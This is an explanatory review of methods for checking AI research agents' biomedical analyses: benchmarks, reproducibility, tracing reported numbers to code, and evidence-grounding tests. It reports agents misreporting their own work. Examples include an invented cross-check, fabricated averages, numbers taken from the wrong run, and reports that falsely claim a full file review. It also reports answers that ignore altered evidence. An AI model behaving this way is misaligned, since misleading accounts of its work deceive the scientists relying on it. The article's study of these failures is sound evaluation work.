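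GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the time, or 31.5% in its more expensive Pro version, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 16.0%. Agents often noticed a warning sign in the data but didn't adjust the analysis for it. Similarly, the agent in BioAgent Bench reported a damaged file and then carried on. One outside reviewer, quoted in OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), thought most agents failed on discrepancies in the data, such as swapped ancestry labels.

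Stronger models were better at acting on what they noticed. In one problem, doctors were more likely to start a drug when a biomarker reached certain levels, and the drug also changed the biomarker. GPT-5.5 used a standard survival model, which can't separate the two effects. GPT-5.6 Sol excluded 818 patients who were already taking the drug and weighted the rest by how likely they had been to start it, which is a recognised solution.

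Scores have risen since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 37.1% for that model and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.6 Sol score is higher than the one from June, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

Simulated data don't guarantee a correct answer key either. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems and found several errors. One reference solution was described as using a standard method for estimating genetic correlation but implemented it incorrectly, so an agent that used the method properly could have failed. Li and Ho corrected these errors, but the other 47 problems had no outside review.

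Anthropic's BioMysteryBench uses real data but asks about facts established independently of the analysis. For example, the agent might have to identify which gene the experimenters had disabled, or which virus a patient had, as confirmed by a laboratory test. The agent can use any method. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 77.4% of the 76 questions that at least one human expert had solved, and 23.5% of the 23 that none had. But few research questions have answers that can be confirmed this way, and the benchmark grades only the final answer, which a model might recognise without doing the analysis.

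Phylo's BiomniBench grades the decisions made during an analysis, such as the choice of statistical test. It can give credit for a sound alternative method if the grading criteria allow for one. In early results on 15 tasks, Biomni Lab scored 65.0 out of 100, senior pharmaceutical scientists 68.5 and junior scientists 48.5. Even the senior scientists lost nearly a third of the points, so some criteria may reflect the preferences of the people who wrote them as well as sound practice.

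## Whether results can be reproduced and traced to the code

A laboratory without published results to compare with can still check whether it gets the same result a second time and whether the numbers in the agent's report came from the analysis the agent ran.

### Three ways to repeat an analysis

People call a result "reproducible" after at least three different checks, and a result can pass one and fail another.

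Rerunning the same code on the same data tests whether the files are complete and whether the result depends on chance or on one computer's setup. It does not show whether the analysis was right. For example, if an agent has swapped the "treated" and "untreated" labels, its script will produce the same reversed table every time.

Running the same agent again with the same data and instructions shows how much the result depends on choices the agent happened to make. If five runs give five different lists of genes, no single list deserves much trust. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence for a result than disagreement is against it, because runs of one model tend to share the same misunderstandings. For example, all five could swap the labels if the sample sheet is confusing.

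Having someone else analyse the raw data without seeing the agent's code is the check most likely to catch the swap. It is also the most expensive, and a disagreement can be hard to interpret because two sound methods may give different answers. All three checks can miss an error in the data themselves, such as mislabelled tubes, and finding it may take a new experiment.

*Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* (Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose results varied between runs. Two users gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt and measurements on several hundred drug-like molecules, and asked it to predict three properties. In one run it averaged its scores over several random splits of the data into training and test sets, while in the other it used a single split. Scores were similar for two of the properties but clearly different for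 microsomal stability, which is how well a compound survives liver enzymes.

ChatGPT-5.5 did the same task and reported correlations of up to 0.78 between its predictions and the measurements. It had relied partly on columns that described the experiments rather than the molecules' structure. Rerunning its code would probably have reproduced the 0.78, but the correlation fell sharply when the researchers supplied cleaned files.

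### How often human code runs again

Code written by people often fails the easiest of these checks. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, collected 27,271 notebooks (files that combine code with its results) linked to papers in PubMed Central. Of the 22,578 notebooks in Python, 15,817 came with a list of the software they needed. The researchers could install everything on the list for 10,388 notebooks, which they ran automatically. Only 1,203 finished without an error, and 879 of those gave the same results as the original (8.5% of the notebooks run and 3.9% of all the Python notebooks).

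Many of the failures probably had minor causes, such as a missing package or a file path that existed only on the author's computer, and a person could have fixed some in minutes. The figure therefore shows how rarely published code works as supplied, but doesn't measure how often the findings are wrong.

### How scientists rated Kosmos

In November 2025, Mitchener and colleagues evaluated Kosmos mostly through fresh analysis. They took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and sorted them into data analysis, literature review and synthesis, meaning an interpretation that combines the two. Scientists then tried to confirm each statement with their own analysis or literature search, without access to the code or papers Kosmos had cited.

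| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The paper gives only the percentages and the total of 102, but only one set of counts fits them. The 85.5% can't be compared with the 8.5% for notebooks, because the scientists wrote their own analyses and never had to get Kosmos's code to run.

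Synthesis statements, which interpret the results, did worst. Because there were only 19, their true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

An average report contains three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each. At the overall error rate, about 15 to 20 of the report's claims would be wrong, and nothing would show which ones. The citations show where each claim came from, but a reader still has to judge whether the claim is right.

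Two features of the evaluation may have raised the scores a little. The developers chose the three reports, describing them as representative. They also clarified statements when poor wording or missing information left a scientist unsure, then asked for a definite verdict, so some verdicts apply to a clearer statement than the one in the report.

Mitchener and colleagues also had their data-analysis agent test two findings about ageing and Alzheimer's disease five times each on the original data, and every run supported the finding. On a separate set of human brain data, four of five runs supported one of the findings. But the agent's instructions included the claim being tested, in one case with the exact point at which a group of proteins began to decline faster. The runs are therefore evidence that the calculations can be reproduced, but not that Kosmos would make the same discovery again.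 Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, and that the direction of its research depends on how the user words the objective.

### An attempt to falsify its claims

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, independently tested Kosmos on radiation biology, using public data on cancer and other human cells. They rebuilt its analyses and, for each claim, repeated the calculation with 5,000 or 10,000 random genes or sets of genes. If many of these matched Kosmos's result, the genes it had picked were not unusual.

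| Kosmos's claim | Result | Random choices that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of DNA-damage genes predicts the response of p53, a protein that reacts to such damage | Correlation −0.40, 4 cell lines | 75.6% | Not supported |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation switches certain genes off | Correlation 0.23, 16 cell lines | 34.1% | Not supported |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation switches certain genes on | Correlation 0.70, 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Supported |
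| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | Concordance index 0.613, 248 patients | 1.7% | Uncertain |

The concordance index is the chance of correctly ranking two patients by how soon their cancer returns, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Nusrat and Nusrat call the twelve-gene result uncertain because 37% of random gene sets did as well on another measure, the size of the difference in risk.

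The p53 claim was weaker than "not supported" suggests. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance one time in 12, or about 8% of the time. No result from four cell lines could therefore meet the usual 5% threshold. Kosmos presented the link as a discovery even though there were too few data to show whether it exists.

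The success with CDO1 also calls for caution. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes had an equally strong correlation. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes for a strong correlation, finding one in the same data is unsurprising. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the datasets Kosmos had analysed, so a real test would need new cell lines.

Random genes are also a rather easy comparison, because the expression levels of genes in the same biological pathway tend to rise and fall together. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest matching the random sets more closely to the originals.

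### Kosmos in the hands of outside users

Gulluoglu and colleagues described three more runs in case studies from June 2026. In the first, they asked Kosmos to find public data and identify why some patients with inflammatory diseases don't respond to treatment. After about eight hours, it produced a polished report that claimed several major discoveries. Kosmos had missed two important patient datasets, TAURUS and UNITI-2, in a field where a dataset may cover only tens of patients. It had also treated two nearly identical datasets from one research group as independent, an error that rerunning the code would not have revealed. A model trained on one of them and tested on the other would appear to work on new patients, even though the two datasets contained much the same data.

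The researchers then gave Kosmos a table they had prepared. In one of its analyses, Kosmos used much the same method as they had, training a model on all but one patient group and testing it on the group left out. Its average score was 0.510, compared with 0.63 for the researchers' analysis and 0.5 for guessing. They attributed the gap to Kosmos trying fewer kinds of model. Many of the genes Kosmos identified were also ones the researchers had found.

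Kosmos did best on the molecules, where it beat the human experts on solubility and microsomal stability. It reported several test scores for each property without committing to one model in advance, and picking the highest score afterwards makes a model look better than it is. Even its lower scores were good, so the success is real, although Gulluoglu and colleagues did not have time to check all the steps.

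These studies cover only a few tasks chosen by their authors, so they can't establish an error rate for Kosmos. They do suggest first checking which datasets Kosmos used, whether those datasets are independent, and whether there are enough samples to support the conclusion.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

An agent can run a sound analysis and still report it wrongly. The most detailed studies of this come from outside biomedicine, where agents have published complete sets of papers, code and results. Error rates may differ in biomedical work, but the same mistakes are possible wherever an agent writes up many similar results.

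Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced numbers in papers written by nine AI agents back to the agents' files. The papers covered physics, chemistry, materials science and related computing problems. Of 256 numbers from 18 papers, they excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 matched the right result in the files and 53 did not.

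Six of those 53 were missing from the files. The other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. Sometimes the agent had reported a standard deviation as a mean, or a single run's result as the average of three. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers are in the files but misreported in this way. A biomedical equivalent would be reporting a drug's effect in liver cells as its effect in kidney cells.

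Searching the agent's files for a reported number failed to catch 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. For example, one paper gave a result of 0.1000, which appeared in 24 places in the files, but the closest match was a configuration setting.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares labels. Let *C* be the set of words around the number in the paper and *E* the set of words that label a matching value in the files. Then

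score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|),

where the bars mean the number of words in a set. The score rises with the number of shared words and falls when the labels are long and general. For instance, a sentence about "half-chain entropy" with the value 0.8749 matched a file entry named `half_chain_entropy_bits` with the value 0.87487. It scored 0.38, well above the threshold of 0.12.

The checker then repeats the search with ten slightly altered numbers, such as 0.8751. It certifies the original number only if no altered number scores as high, which guards against chance matches in files that contain many similar values.

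The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were correct. Most of the numbers it did not certify were also correct (57% in one sample and 72% in the other), so a failed check is a reason to look at the files, not evidence that the agent made something up. An LLM judge given the same evidence accepted 95% of the correct numbers, but also 19 of the 47 from the wrong source. In a comparison on 129 of the numbers, the checker and the judge both accepted 52, of which 51 were correct, so using them together seems sensible.

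### Code that does something else

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, compared reports with code in 188 projects in which AI agents tried to improve machine-learning models. They could audit only 96. In 79 of the other 92, the dataset or the trained model was unavailable.

Rerunning the code reproduced the reported scores in 33 of the 96 projects. In eight of those 33, the code did not match the report, so a successful rerun isn't enough to show that a report describes its code accurately. Across all 96 projects, 28 had at least one such mismatch. For example, one report credited an improvement to one way of adding information to the data, but the code used a different technique.

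A failed rerun can also mislead. In one project, the file named as the trained model contained a web page instead. Only the last stage of the analysis could run, and it gave a score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24. Shen and colleagues recorded the rerun as blocked rather than as a mismatch, which is fair because nobody could tell whether the original score was right.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, cover a wider range of science, including some biomedical tasks. They ran eight AI systems on 100 research tasks each and had an AI judge inspect the code, logs and reports from all 800 runs. The judge found code that differed from the described method in 72.1% of runs, and claims it could not trace to the code or logs in 60.5%. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, it agreed with them well overall (κ = 0.75). Fei and colleagues don't report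 its agreement with experts for each type of failure, so these two rates could be quite inaccurate.

### An invented cross-check

In one of those runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro invented a robustness check. It was analysing two historical texts to see how far each explained behaviour by heredity or by environment. It reported that it had catalogued 30 passages from one text and 14 from the other, and presented this as confirmation of its main results. The code contained no such catalogue, only about 20 features with scores that the agent itself had assigned.

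The LLM judge that graded the result gave it 1.0, the highest score, on every measure, but had not compared the report with the code. A second AI judge, which could open all the files, found the fault when it examined the same run. In biomedicine, the equivalent would be a claim that the finding held in a second group of patients, with no such analysis in the files. Such a claim makes readers trust the main result more, so it is worth tracing before the main result.

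The code can also reveal what a report leaves out. MiniMax M3 was combining results from several growth trials, but one paper's figures were in images the model could not read. It made up averages from assumed starting values, then used those averages to calculate effect sizes and confidence intervals. Comments in its code described the averages as reconstructed.

### How Google audits a paper

Google's Science One, a prototype research agent, is designed to prevent such errors as it produces a paper. Meng and Pfister (2026) explain in *Science One Framework* that the agent takes every reference from a Semantic Scholar search and stores the raw scores from its experiments in a file it cannot change. Before it writes the paper, it links each claim to a source, such as a line in a log, and a separate program checks the claim against that source. If a claim goes further than its source, the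 system rewords it more cautiously.

The team also built an audit that can be applied to other systems. It has four parts:

1. It runs the submitted code again and compares the score with the one in the paper.
2. It inspects the code for cheating, such as reading the answer file.
3. It looks up every reference in scholarly databases.
4. An LLM judge compares the paper's description of the method with the code.

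The audit covered 75 papers by Science One and other research agents. None of Science One's references was fabricated, compared with up to 21% for the other systems, and rerunning its code reproduced all its scores. Some of the other systems described sophisticated methods when their code used a simple rule.

None of the 75 papers was biomedical. They covered computing problems such as scheduling transactions, where a program can score each solution automatically, so the audit has one number to compare. A gene-activity study has thousands of numbers and often no single score. Meng and Pfister work for the company that built both the system and the audit. The reference check tests only whether a paper exists, so a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim would pass. The most useful idea for biomedicine is probably the unchangeable record of results, because it doesn't require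 a single score.

### What to save

All these checks depend on what the laboratory or the agent has kept.

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| Code | Include every script, and the settings for the final run |
| Data version | Public databases change, so record the release and the download date |
| Software environment | ChatGPT-5.5's script for reading chemical structures failed in Gulluoglu and colleagues' test until they dealt with mismatched package versions |
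| Random seeds | These are the starting values for random steps, and without them a rerun may give slightly different numbers |
| Model version and instructions | Another model, or another wording of the question, may lead to a different analysis |
| Tool-call log | This shows which files the agent opened, which searches it ran and what came back |
| Result files | Without them, nobody can trace a number in the report to a particular run |

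The tool-call log matters because an agent's own account of its work is unreliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. A log of opened files would show which required files the agent had skipped.

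Companies update and withdraw their models, so saving a model's name and version doesn't guarantee that anyone can run the same agent later. The code and data last longer, so they should be enough to regenerate the results without the agent. A scientist who analyses the data afresh needs only the raw data and the question, and shouldn't look at the agent's code until the new analysis is finished.

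## Whether an answer depends on the evidence supplied

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave an AI agent data on individual cells from human hamstring tendon and asked which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The correct answer is PECAM1, but they had deleted that gene from the data. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, reported that PECAM1 was missing but still chose it as "the only option left", and the benchmark's ordinary scoring gave it full marks.

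An answer is grounded in the evidence supplied if that evidence determined it, so that the answer changes when the evidence changes. This answer stayed the same after the evidence for it was removed.

### Why a single run can't settle it

Suppose two agents analyse the original tendon data. Both run the same code, see that PECAM1 is most active in endothelial cells, and answer PECAM1. Someone then swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, in every cell. The first agent changes its answer to PAX7, while the second still answers PECAM1. Only the first agent's answer depended on the data. A grader that saw only the original runs would have to give both agents the same score, because their code, output and answers were identical.

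Zhang and Li prove that no score from a single run on the original data can establish that an agent's answer is grounded in the evidence, however closely the grader reads the agent's reasoning. A single run can settle the question only when the agent never opens the data, because its answer can't depend on data it hasn't read.

Many benchmarks compare average scores with and without the data, but this doesn't show whether a particular answer depended on the data. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DiscoveryBench, a test of drawing hypotheses from datasets. Llama 3 scored 11.5 without the data and 12.1 with them. The data evidently added little on average, but some individual hypotheses may still have depended on them.

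### Three altered versions of each dataset

In October 2026, Zhang and Li published a test that changes the data and observes whether the answer follows. It has four steps:

1. Before running any agent, they choose a statistic that decides the question from the data. For the tendon question, it is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. The gene with the highest value is the answer that the data support.
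2. They make three altered versions of the dataset. One keeps the evidence and changes only irrelevant details, such as the order of the cells. The second withdraws the evidence, for example by deleting PECAM1. The third reverses it, for example by swapping PECAM1 with PAX7, so that the data now support PAX7.
3. They recalculate the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit did what it should.
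4. They run the same agent with the same instructions on every version, each time in a fresh workspace without web access. In a separate run, the agent gets only the question and some background.

The edits must not leave traces of the original evidence. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file. The datasets also contained ready-made summaries that would still have shown the original evidence. Zhang and Li therefore used the same program to remove such traces from every version, including the original.

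Zhang and Li took the questions from BAISBench, a set of 193 multiple-choice questions about published single-cell studies. One statistic could decide only 22 of them, and in four of those the original data did not support the benchmark's answer. That left 18 questions from 13 studies. They also used four GeneBench-Pro problems with simulated data.

### Evidence-grounded accuracy, worked on one question

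Let *a*(original), *a*(withdrawn) and *a*(reversed) be the agent's answers on three versions of the data, *k* the benchmark's answer and *r* the answer that the reversed data support. Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of runs that meet all three of these conditions:

- *a*(original) = *k*
- *a*(withdrawn) ≠ *a*(original), or the agent states that the data don't support an answer
- *a*(reversed) = *r*

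A stricter version accepts only the explicit statement in the second condition. Neither version uses the dataset with irrelevant changes, which is a separate check that answers don't change for no reason.

Zhang and Li ran six agents on the tendon question, five of them three times each and the sixth once. All 16 runs gave PECAM1 as the answer on the original data.

| Runs | Evidence withdrawn | Evidence reversed | Grounded? |
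|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (3) | PECAM1, but states that the data don't support an answer | PAX7 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6-Terra (2) | PECAM1 | PAX7 | No |
| All others (11) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | No |

Accuracy on this question is therefore 16/16 and evidence-grounded accuracy is 3/16, or 19%. The three Haiku runs still chose PECAM1 after its deletion because they had to choose something, but they earn credit for reporting the problem. The 13 other runs reported that the data partly supported their answer, which earns no credit.

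### From 95% to 41%

Over all 18 questions, the three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
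| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni, with Sonnet 5 | 100% | not run | 67% | 39% |

Chance variation between runs explains little of the gap. The Claude agents gave the same answer 98% of the time after irrelevant changes, as often as when they repeated the original task.

When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents stated in only 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the benchmark's answer. When the evidence supported the opposite answer, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

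Haiku, the least accurate of the six agents, has the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead comes from cases where it changed its answer after the evidence was withdrawn but didn't report that anything was missing. The stricter version of the measure doesn't count these cases, and under it all six agents score between 17% and 28%. There are too few questions for the ranking to be reliable, and Zhang and Li found no significant difference between it and the ranking by accuracy.

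### Hiding the names of the genes

An agent may fail to follow reversed evidence because it can't do the analysis, or because it relies on prior knowledge instead. To distinguish these causes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten questions and their data with a code such as G21386. The numbers stayed the same, but the agent could no longer identify genes such as PECAM1 by name.

| Claude agents, ten questions | Names visible | Names hidden |
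|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Benchmark credit after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents could do the analysis, because they were right 91% of the time with only the data to go on. The two GPT models changed in the same way. Credit fell less after withdrawal because an agent could still check the three remaining genes, rule them out and choose the one it couldn't find.

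In a separate experiment, Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, gave Claude a table of 100 genes in colorectal cancer and asked for the 20 best drug targets based only on the table. KRAS, a well-known cancer gene, ranked first when gene names were visible and fifth when codes replaced them. It ranked first partly because drugs against it already exist, which the table didn't show. Across four cancers, hiding the names changed 16% of the top 20, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. The named and coded rankings included the same number of targets that already have approved drugs. Cuccarese argues that a researcher should be able to see how much of a ranking comes from knowledge outside the table, but doesn't claim that the coded ranking is better, since knowing that KRAS is treatable is useful.

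### How far the 41% can be trusted

Eighteen questions is a small sample. When Zhang and Li resampled the questions at random, the 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 followed reversed evidence ran from 39% to 80%. The questions are also unusual, because few research questions come down to one statistic. Six of them ask for marker genes, which the Claude models named correctly 96% of the time without any data, but an agent working on a little-studied tissue would have less to recall.

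The wording of some questions also encourages agents to answer from memory. The tendon question is which marker "was used" to identify the cells. The original researchers used PECAM1, and later changes to the file don't alter that, so an agent that answers from memory is arguably answering the question as written.

Much of the failure after evidence was withdrawn came from the multiple-choice format, which offered no suitable answer. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never when the data were intact. Credit for the old answer fell from 77% to 31%. The option helped little with reversed evidence, where the data do support an answer.

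The measure also excludes correct answers that agents may have reached by elimination. The two GPT-5.6-Terra runs in the tendon example chose PECAM1 after its deletion, possibly because the other three genes mark other kinds of cell, and they followed the data when the evidence was reversed. Ruling out alternatives is sound reasoning if the agent does it from the data. About a fifth of the Claude agents' correct answers fit this pattern, and counting them would raise the 41% to about 60%. Some of those agents probably ruled out the alternatives from memory, though, so the fair figure lies between the two.

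Prior knowledge helped much less on the four simulated problems, and the agents did respond to the data there. When an edit should have changed the answer in a known way, such as reversing its sign, the Claude agents' answers changed accordingly 53% of the time. Two runs on identical data agreed only 47% of the time, so the main limit was inconsistent analysis. In one case, Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87 between two groups, and −1.87 after the groups were swapped. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so it scored zero both times, the same as an agent that ignored the swap.

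### When a scientist should distrust the data

A biologist who found PAX7 active in blood vessels and PECAM1 active in muscle stem cells would suspect a labelling error before doubting what is known about these genes. Toker, Feng and Pavlidis (2016), in *Whose sample is it anyway?*, looked for labelling errors in 70 datasets of human gene activity, using three genes that are active in only one sex. In 46% of the datasets, at least one sample's gene activity did not match its labelled sex, although this affected only 2% of all samples. A larger analysis, *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data*, found such mismatches in 52% of human studies. Toker and colleagues trusted established biology over the labels, much as the agents did when they kept PECAM1.

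How much evidence should overturn an established belief follows from Bayes' rule, which Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, applies to AI agents:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the data are if the new claim is true than if the familiar one is. Suppose a biologist puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 that PECAM1, not PAX7, is the endothelial marker, and thinks that one file in 100 has an error that would make the two look swapped. The swapped data are then at most 100 times more probable if PAX7 really is the marker. The odds still favour PECAM1 by at least 10 to 1, so keeping the old answer is reasonable.

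Evidence-grounded accuracy gives no credit when a model notices that the data contradict known biology and answers from known biology instead. In one run, Sonnet 5 found that RHO, a gene typical of the eye's rod cells, was far more active in the data for cone cells. It reported the contradiction, suggested that the column was mislabelled and answered "rods" from known biology. A good analyst might do the same, but the run is scored as if the model had never looked at the data.

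This objection explains only some of the results. According to Zhang and Li, most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. When a reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in cell-type proportions, agents followed it only slightly more often (67%) than reversals in general. On two questions about which gene is more active in diseased tissue, where a surprising result is quite possible, the Claude agents followed the reversed data in 17% of runs.

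Hiding the gene names keeps an agent from answering from memory, but it also removes knowledge that a careful agent would use to question the data. The rise from 58% to 93% shows that the agents sometimes preferred prior knowledge to the data, but not how often they were wrong to do so. Asking them to report both what the data show and what they believe would separate their reading of the data from their prior knowledge.

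Agents can also disregard their own analysis even when the data are sound. In one of Chauhan's simulated physics problems, the true drag force was proportional to speed raised to the power of 1.6. The agent's fit gave about 1.54, but the agent reported the familiar power of 1 because that was simpler. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, too few to tell how common this is.

A further check against the data can filter out such answers. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) describes a system that looked for patterns in deliberately altered data. Its language model kept proposing hypotheses from memory, but the system tested each one on data it had set aside, and the hypotheses that passed matched the altered patterns.

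### Judges that reward the expected answer

Zhang and Li used the same runs to test the graders. They gave an LLM judge the question, the benchmark's answer and a shortened record of the agent's work, but didn't tell it that the data had been changed. For the reversed datasets, they calculated the probability that a run that followed the evidence scored higher than one that didn't, counting ties as half. This probability should be close to 1 for a good grader and would be 0.5 for one that scored at random.

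| Grader | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to grade grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0.11 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol as judge | 0.10 | 0.73 |

Under ordinary instructions, both judges nearly always preferred the run that ignored the evidence. This was partly by design, because editing the data had made the judges' answer key wrong. On unedited data, an agent that follows the evidence also matches the key and scores well. But a key can be wrong even when nobody has edited the data, as in the four questions that Zhang and Li had to exclude. In such cases, a judge like this would mark down an agent for reading the data correctly.

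The judge could have detected the problem in many cases. After Zhang and Li deleted the gene TMPRSS2, Sonnet 5 wrote that the gene was absent and that its answer was a low-confidence extrapolation. Opus, the judge, gave this run 6 out of 10. When Zhang and Li told it to give low scores to answers that the agent's own analysis didn't support, even if they matched the reference, Opus lowered the run's score to 2.

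The new instructions helped less with withdrawn evidence, and Zhang and Li have not compared the judges' scores with those of human experts. A judge told to grade grounding still sees only one run. It can penalise an agent that admits to guessing, but not one that describes a sound analysis and would have given the same answer whatever the evidence. Its score also depends on the material it receives and checks. The judge that gave full marks to an invented cross-check did so because it never compared the report with the code.

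The two judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 across the original and altered data, and the judges agreed perfectly on which answers were correct. Both used the same answer key and made the same mistake, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

### What a fixed checklist adds

OpenBioRQ, the set of unsolved questions that Jeong also used to audit citations, has no answer key. Jeong first had language models judge answers on general qualities, and the rank correlation between different judges' scores was only 0.35. The correlation rose to 0.82 when the judges used a fixed checklist for each question.

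A language model writes the checklist before any grading begins. It has five to eight criteria, each with a weight *w* from 1 to 3. The judge gives each criterion a verdict *v* of 1 (met), 0.5 (partly met) or 0 (not met), and

score = sum of (*w* × *v*) / sum of *w*.

An answer passes if it scores at least 0.5. The table applies this threshold and Jeong's criteria to an imaginary answer that cites nothing. The question is whether treatments acting on the brain's waste-clearance pathway could slow Alzheimer's disease.

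| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions sleep drugs that improve clearance in preclinical studies | 3 | 1 |
| Mentions the position of the water channel AQP4 as a target | 2 | 0 |
| Admits that no treatment aimed at the pathway has entered Alzheimer's trials | 3 | 1 |
| Admits that better clearance may not be enough to alter the disease | 3 | 0 |
| Cites real preclinical evidence | 2 | 0 |
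| Doesn't claim that such treatments are proven | 3 | 1 |
| Doesn't invent trial results or citations | 2 | 1 |

The answer scores 11/18, or 0.61, and passes without any sources. A pass therefore shows that an answer covers the expected points with suitable caution, which a model could do from memory.

The rise to 0.82 is in agreement between language models. Such a rise would be expected when both judges have the same list of specific points to look for, even if the list left out something important. Jeong has postponed the comparison with medical experts. A rank correlation also does not show whether one judge is stricter than the other. When Claude Opus 4.7 regraded the hardest questions, each model's pass rate changed by no more than 4.1 percentage points, but agreement with the first judge on whether a particular answer passed was lower (κ = 0.65).

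A judge's agreement with experts would also need to be checked for the specific quality being judged. Zhang and colleagues point out that a judge that matches experts on how well an answer covers its subject may still be poor at judging its citations. They also cite a study in which judges agreed with experts about which systems were best but agreed less well about individual answers. A researcher who relies on a single answer needs a judge that agrees with experts about individual answers.

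### Tracing an error to the step where it began

Changing the data shows whether an answer depends on them, but not where an agent's reasoning went wrong. In August 2026, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, introduced a framework called SCHEMA that edits the agent's reasoning instead. It works on questions that an agent has answered wrongly:

1. One language model lists the claims in each step and compares them with papers and web pages.
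2. Another replaces a false claim with a corrected one and leaves the earlier steps as they were.
3. The agent continues from the edited step. If it now gets the right answer, the framework treats the false claim as the cause. If not, it tries other claims until it reaches a limit.

Feng and colleagues applied this to 141 failed runs on questions about proteins and repaired 65 (46.1%). The most common fault was a mapping error, in which the agent found the right evidence but connected it to the wrong answer. Corrections repaired 33 of 68 mapping errors (48.5%) and 13 of 36 factual errors (36.1%). Feng and colleagues attribute the lower rate for factual errors to later steps building on them, but with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance.

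The 46.1% repair rate probably overstates how many causes the method found. The inserted text corrects the false claim, but it also tells the agent to reconsider the choices, which gives it another try. If an agent had a one in five chance of choosing correctly on each new try, three tries would repair 49% of the failures even if the corrections made no difference. A comparison with edits that only asked the agent to reconsider would show how much the corrections contributed. The method also requires a wrong answer, so it would never examine the run that chose PECAM1 after its deletion.

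The second part of SCHEMA scores the seriousness of errors. It builds a network of biomedical concepts from the literature and gives more weight to claims about well-connected ones. If *d* is the number of links a concept has, then

weight = 1 + log(1 + *d*),

and a claim about a concept outside the network gets a weight of 1. Each claim has a penalty of 0 if the sources support it, 0.5 if nobody can verify it and 1 if they refute it. The severity of a run is the weighted average of these penalties. Using natural logarithms, a concept with 99 links has a weight of about 5.6. If a run makes one claim about that concept and one about a concept outside the network, and only one of them is false, the severity is 0.85 when the false claim concerns the well-connected concept and 0.15 when it concerns the other.

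This is a reasonable way to decide which errors to check first, although a concept may have many links simply because many people study it. Severity can also differ between models with the same accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini each answered 59% of 800 protein questions correctly, but their severity scores were 0.362 and 0.268, respectively.

Feng and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. The tendon example shows that a correct answer can lack support, but their severity scores are weak evidence for the broader conclusion. By default, SCHEMA calculates severity only for runs with wrong answers, so the scores mainly measure how badly a model reasons when it fails. GPT-4o judged nearly all the claims, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked its verdicts against experts on a large scale.

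## The argument for checking evidence before relying on an assistant

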